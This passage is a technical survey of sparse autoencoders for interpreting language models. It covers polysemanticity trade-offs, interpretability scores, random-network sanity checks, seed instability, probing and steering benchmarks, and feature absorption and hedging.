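As a small example of the conflict, let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be perpendicular unit vectors that each represent a concept. Half of all inputs are v₁ + v₂, 30% are v₃, 10% are v₁ and 10% are v₂. The dictionary has room for two atoms, which can both be active at once, and each coefficient is 0 or 1.

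| Atoms | Squared error | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ and v₃ | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| v₁ and v₂ | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| v₁ + v₂ and v₃ | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The dictionary with a mixed atom has the lowest error and the lowest L0. It reconstructs the most common input with one atom and fails only on the 20% of inputs that contain v₁ or v₂ alone. It is the best of the three by the usual standard, but it has no atom for either v₁ or v₂.

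With a third atom, the dictionary could have one atom per concept and no error, at an average L0 of 1.5. But if only one atom can be active at a time, those three atoms have an error of 0.5, because they miss half of v₁ + v₂ whenever it occurs. Replacing v₂ with v₁ + v₂ reduces the error to 0.1. Adding atoms therefore doesn't remove the incentive to mix concepts when the L0 limit is lower than the number of concepts present.

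The best dictionary depends on how often concepts occur together, even if they are statistically independent. Suppose v₁ and v₂ each appear in 90% of inputs and v₃ in half of them, all independently. With two atoms, the best dictionary of single concepts leaves out v₃ and has an error of 0.5. A dictionary of v₁ + v₂ and v₃ has an error of 0.18, because exactly one of v₁ and v₂ is present in 18% of inputs.

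Mencattini and colleagues also prove that, for any data and any family of autoencoders, adding a limit on polysemanticity can never reduce the lowest L0 achievable at a given error, or the lowest error achievable at a given L0. This is because the limit only removes autoencoders from the family, and the best of a smaller set can't beat the best of the larger one. The same is true of any extra requirement, and the resulting increase in L0 or error could be zero. The argument that there is a real increase relies on examples like the one above and on simulations.

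In one simulation, an autoencoder with three atoms learned from data with four concepts. Its atoms started out close to single concepts and rotated into mixtures as the error fell, so ordinary training can find such mixtures. In a larger simulation, TopK autoencoders learned from data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, with k from 1 to 8 and a penalty on polysemanticity of varying strength. Less polysemantic dictionaries had a higher error at the same k. Twenty directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so some of this extra error may come from overlap between concepts, which the theory excludes, rather than from concepts occurring together.

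Nobody can measure polysemanticity in a language model directly, because the true concepts are unknown, so Mencattini and colleagues examined nine SAEBench scores as possible proxies. They expect an autoencoder with both a lower L0 and a lower error than another to be the more polysemantic of the two. On TopK autoencoders for Gemma, the automated interpretability score contradicted this expectation for 89% of such pairs. The best score, which is based on simple classifiers, contradicted it for 35%.

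Mencattini and colleagues conclude that none of the scores clearly tracks polysemanticity. That may be right, but the audit is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The theorem is about the least polysemantic autoencoder possible at a given L0 and error, whereas the audit compares trained autoencoders, which may not reach that minimum. One trained autoencoder can be worse than another in error, L0 and polysemanticity at once, so even a perfect measure could fail the audit. They present the audit as evidence of a mismatch, not as a definitive measurement of interpretability.

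Artificial data allow a more direct check because their features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a large benchmark of this kind, with correlated and hierarchical features in superposition. As in language models, better reconstruction did not always come with better learned features. SPATIAL-SAE is an example from images: it improved concept recovery but usually made reconstruction worse.

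Matching-pursuit autoencoders reconstructed activations better on SynthSAEBench, but they did so by fitting the interference between overlapping features, without learning the true features. Costa and colleagues argued for these autoencoders based on how well they reconstruct handwritten digits, and this result weakens that argument. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more powerful encoders in general can easily overfit in this way.

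## Whether the learned features are interpretable and stable

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features, so researchers also score the features themselves. Because they don't know a language model's true features, they rely on indirect scores, each of which can be high for the wrong reason.

### How researchers score interpretability

The simplest way to test whether a feature is interpretable is to have a person read the passages on which it is most active and judge whether they have something in common. This is slow, so studies usually cover a few hundred features at most. It can also mislead. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites earlier work in which a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset the passages came from.

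Automated scoring gives the rater's job to a language model, as in O'Neill and colleagues' test on GPT-2, where one copy explained each feature and another used the explanation to predict its activity. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three versions of this test:

- *Simulation* asks for predicted activity and correlates it with the real values.
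- *Detection* asks which passages contain a token that activates the feature.
- *Fuzzing* marks some tokens in each passage and asks whether the marks are in the right places.

Detection and fuzzing take much less computation than simulation. However, a vague explanation can pass detection if the passages that don't activate the feature are chosen at random. For a feature that responds only to the word "plaintiff", the explanation "legal text" would still pick out most of the right passages.

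The monosemanticity score of an image feature is typically the average similarity between all pairs of images that activate it, as rated by a separate image model, with strongly activating images counting for more. Suppose a feature responds equally to dogs and lorries, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between them. About half of all pairs are mixed, so the score is about 0.5, compared with 0.9 for a feature that responds only to dogs. The score depends on what the separate model rates as similar, so a feature for danger could score poorly because dangerous things look different from one another.

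*Sparse probing* uses labelled data. Researchers pick the k features whose average coefficients differ most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, then train a linear classifier on those features alone. High accuracy with k = 1 suggests that a single feature tracks the concept. But among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any given concept by chance.

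The last method changes a feature and observes what the language model does. To *clamp* feature i, one replaces its coefficient zᵢ with a chosen value α, decodes the edited code and adds back the original reconstruction error. Everything else cancels, so the activation x becomes

x + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ.

Clamping gives causal evidence, which the other methods lack. But as the formula shows, it mainly tests the direction of the atom dᵢ and provides little evidence about whether the encoder activates the feature on the right inputs. A large α can also push the activation far outside its normal range.

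### Evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known positive results come from Templeton and colleagues. They picked four features with straightforward meanings and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each from 0 (the explanation is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations fitted the explanations very well, weak ones less so. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The feature also responded to sentences about the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text.

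Hand-picked features are weak evidence about typical ones, so the team also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. The features were significantly easier to explain on average, and a manual check of 50 of each gave the same result. In a random sample from the million-atom dictionary, 82% of features had a correlation of at most 0.3 with every neuron in the earlier layers, so most were not copies of those neurons. The advantage over neurons may be smaller in other models, since Ye and colleagues found Gemma's and Llama's neurons nearly as easy to describe as features once they kept only the ten largest coefficients.

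One feature seems to represent errors in code. It responded to a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the input was correct code, clamping the feature to three times its maximum made Sonnet produce an error message. When the code had a bug, clamping the feature to a large negative value made Sonnet give the output the code would have had without the bug. Another feature responded to functions that perform addition, including functions that add only by calling another function. Clamping it to five times its maximum made Sonnet answer 3 when asked for the output of code that multiplies 1 by 2.

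These experiments are good evidence that some features have the meanings their labels suggest. They mostly test *specificity*, meaning whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure *sensitivity*, meaning whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of texts about a concept.

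### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues asked whether the scores depend on anything a language model has learned. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had random values with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and others had the weights from before training. In a control condition, the trained model received a new random vector for every token, even when the same word recurred. Llama 3.1 70B then explained 100 features from each autoencoder and took the fuzzing test.

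For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

A random network can produce interpretable features because it preserves structure in its input. If the input is Dz with a sparse code z, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, which has a new dictionary WD but the same sparse code. A feature for the word "the" can therefore appear in a random network, and its explanation will be correct.

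The features of trained and random models did differ in how many distinct tokens activated them. In trained models this number rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract, while in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not by itself show that an autoencoder has found learned computation. They do not claim that autoencoders on trained models fail to find it.

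### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised the autoencoder. They first tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. With more realistic frequencies, where a few features are common and most are rare, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

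This data is unusually crowded. The earlier rough estimate of the dimensions needed for nonlinear recovery, k·ln(M/k), is about 101 here, slightly more than the 100 available. For the team's Gemma-2-2B autoencoders, which have 73,728 atoms with 160 active, it is about 980, well below Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The near-perfect TopK result shows that recovery was possible despite the crowding, at least with equal frequencies.

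On Gemma, the team compared ordinary training with three restricted versions. One fixed the atoms at random values, another fixed the encoder matrix, and the third let each atom move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The results for BatchTopK at layer 12 were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
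|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Atoms near their random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Atoms fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The causal editing test, RAVEL, replaces some of the coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. On automated explanations, the version with atoms near their random starting values scored 0.88 and the fully trained version scored 0.90. With a fixed encoder, roughly 30% of features scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

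Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the restricted versions match fully trained autoencoders is too strong. In their significance tests across models and layers, full training was better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-feature probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equal.

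The versions with restricted atoms still learn their encoders. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and explanations and probing measure only this activity, not the atoms, so good scores don't show that random features are interpretable. Holding the encoder fixed is the fairer test for these two measures, and it usually lowered scores more than restricting the atoms did.

An atom that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can also learn a good deal, because training can still add a perpendicular component of length up to 0.6 in any direction. This freedom doesn't fully explain the results, since raising the limit to 0.95 lowered the causal editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Even with these reservations, the gaps are small enough that a good score on a standard test is weak evidence by itself. Korznikov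 and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and suggest that new designs should beat these baselines by a wide margin.

### Different seeds, different features

If an autoencoder found a model's true features, training it again from another random start should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 atoms each on activations from a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They then paired features one to one between the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder row and its atom were matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

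Only 42% of the features were shared between autoencoders, and only 30% for a dictionary of 131,072 atoms on Llama 3 8B. Among nine Pythia autoencoders, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries and more active atoms reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones at similar sparsity, although they usually reconstruct less well.

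Shared features were easier to explain on average, but many unshared ones also had good explanations. One unshared feature, with a detection score of 0.91, responded to definite articles and similar words in formal and legal language. The feature it was paired with in the other autoencoder was unrelated and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Any single run therefore misses interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

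A larger study suggests the disagreement is less serious than it appears from these percentages. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 atoms on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Part of the difference from the earlier figures probably comes from the smaller dictionary and from comparing only atoms, not encoder rows.

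Most features were either stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, or unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Substrings appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features but only 11% of those for stable features, which more often concerned phrases or broader meanings.

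The unstable atoms also spanned similar subspaces in different runs, even though the individual atoms differed. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one run learns the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

Two sets of perpendicular unit vectors can span the same three dimensions even though no atom in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any atom in the other. Under the usual threshold of 0.7, all of these atoms would count as unshared. If activations vary freely within those dimensions, there may not be a reason to prefer either set.

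Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most stable ones to initialize a new autoencoder. After a little more training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. This makes the dictionary more repeatable, but its features can still be wrong if every run makes the same mistake.

### Classifiers on codes and on raw activations

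If features correspond to the concepts a model uses, they should help detect those concepts, especially when labelled data are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, mainly with activations from Gemma-2-9B. They compared classifiers that used 16 or 128 autoencoder features with alternatives that included logistic regression and small neural networks on the raw activations.

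"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" compares two imaginary practitioners, one limited to ordinary methods and the other also able to use autoencoders. For each task, both choose the method that does best on validation data and then apply it to test data, so autoencoders get no credit for wins that nobody could have predicted. With plenty of balanced data, the second practitioner chose an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall than the first. Autoencoders also gave no average benefit when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did not help when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

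A feature for the phrase "living room" was active on the English phrase but not on the French one, unlike Sonnet's multilingual feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French test sentences.

An earlier study from Anthropic reported a slight advantage for autoencoders when it took each feature's maximum over all tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this raised the share of datasets on which autoencoders won from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also improved the competing method, using attention with a learned query to combine the raw activations of all tokens, the share fell to 8.7%. These percentages would fit one, nine and four wins out of 46 datasets, though the paper mentions 60, so the differences may come from only a few tasks.

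Features helped find faults in data. One feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a standard test of grammaticality. In a sample of CoLA's labels, 25% were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models. Logistic regression on raw activations revealed the same problem, but the feature came with examples and a description to inspect.

The study also compared eight autoencoder designs and found no statistically significant improvement from the newer ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' per-input coding later beat raw activations by only a fraction of a point on average. Even the model's true features might offer only a small advantage over a classifier that can learn any direction, so poor classification results don't prove that the learned features are meaningless.

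### Steering

Steering a model's output is a more demanding test, because an atom has to influence the model in the intended way. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models from the automatically written labels of released autoencoders. In the steering test, a language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. The detection test used AUC.

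| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, feature found by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature found from examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tuning trains a small addition to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, which the team introduced, learns one direction for both detecting and steering a concept. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. These methods and the linear classifier learned from up to 144 labelled examples per concept, whereas an autoencoder learns its features without labels.

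Choosing the feature from examples raised the autoencoder's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable feature often existed but was mislabeled. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels account for some of the autoencoders' results. But better detection did not improve steering. The linear classifier was also excellent at detection but had almost no ability to steer.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, reply that most of the gap disappears if researchers choose features by their effect on the model's output. The text that activates a feature is a poor guide to what amplifying the feature does.

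Jørgensen and Hansen instead changed how features get their labels. They compared the features' activity with the tags people had given Stack Exchange posts, kept up to 50 of the best matches that also affected the output, and chose a separate steering strength for each. On topics from several forums, the results were close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* but below prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that some of the concepts were easier. The gain shows that some autoencoder features steer well, but a typical feature may not, since only the best matches were kept.

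Two later papers look for better ways to find such features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour are not the best choice, and that adding related features may help. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that how closely other atoms crowd a feature's atom partly predicts how strongly one has to amplify the feature, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. On Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted only whether a feature could steer the model at all.

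### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Some faulty features result directly from the training objective. One example is *feature splitting*, in which a small dictionary's feature for mathematics may become separate features for algebra and geometry in a larger one. The objective favours this because an algebra atom can represent "mathematics" and "algebra" with one coefficient instead of two. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate features for words that start with a capital L and a small l. They point out that such splits need not be a problem, since both halves are easy to recognise.

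*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose the activation for "snake" is s + n, where s and n are perpendicular unit vectors, s is the direction for "starts with S", and n is the direction for the rest of what the model represents about the word. With s and n as atoms, the code has two coefficients of 1, so its L0 and L1 are both 2. If the second atom is (s + n)/√2 instead, that atom alone reconstructs the activation exactly with a coefficient of √2, which lowers L0 to 1 and L1 to about 1.41.

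The mixed atom therefore gives a lower value of the objective. The "starts with S" feature still responds to other words that start with S but not to "snake", whose own atom has absorbed that information. A one-pass encoder can easily produce this pattern, since the encoder row s − n gives 1 for s and 0 for s + n. Replacing the encoder with per-input optimisation would not remove the incentive during dictionary learning, because the code that uses the mixed atom would still lower the same objective.

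Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four perpendicular features and four atoms. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general one, the general feature's unit stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present.

They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. One feature identified words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but was inactive on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. The "short" feature's atom had only about a fifth of the main feature's similarity to the "starts with S" direction, but its coefficient was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting the "short" feature to zero strongly reduced Gemma's ability to name the first letter. After the team removed the "starts with S" direction from the atom, setting the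 feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption occurred in every language model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary size or sparsity did not eliminate it. This is a serious problem for uses that depend on sensitivity, such as monitoring for deception, because a feature could look right on every passage that activates it and still fail to activate in particular cases where it should.

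A 2025 paper by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso describes a related fault, *feature hedging*, which occurs when a dictionary is too small for all the concepts. It comes from the reconstruction error instead of the sparsity penalty. Suppose a dictionary has room for one atom, and half of the inputs are v₁ and half are v₁ + v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. If the coefficient is always 1, the atom v₁ gives an average squared error of 0.5, while v₁ + ½v₂ reduces it to 0.25. Minimizing the error therefore mixes half of v₂ into the atom, even though v₂ is absent from half of the inputs.

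### Matryoshka and archetypal autoencoders

Matryoshka autoencoders counter absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the rest. Suppose this part contains only the "starts with S" atom s. On "snake", the first part's squared error is 1 if it reconstructs the input as s, and 2 if the feature is inactive. Absorption lowers the L1 norm by 0.59 on "snake" but adds 1 to the first part's error, so it reduces the total loss only if the sparsity penalty is very strong.

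The same requirement can encourage hedging. Because the first part is itself a small dictionary, it can lower its error by tilting its general atoms towards common specific concepts.

Matryoshka SAEs show mixed results. They lead on most of SAEBench's measures but did not significantly improve classification in Kantamneni and colleagues' study. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data with unequal feature frequencies, they recovered slightly more medium-frequency features than BatchTopK and JumpReLU but missed some of the most common ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite work in which training ever larger parts of a dictionary in order made features more consistent across runs.

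Archetypal autoencoders restrict the atoms to weighted averages of real activations instead of changing the loss. This makes dictionaries more stable because it limits the directions the atoms can take in different runs. In the example with two sets of three atoms, if no activation has a negative entry, then no weighted average of activations can have one either, which rules out the second set.

But the constraint does not prevent absorption. The mixed atom for "snake" points along s + n, which is a real activation, so archetypal autoencoders trained from different seeds could all learn it.
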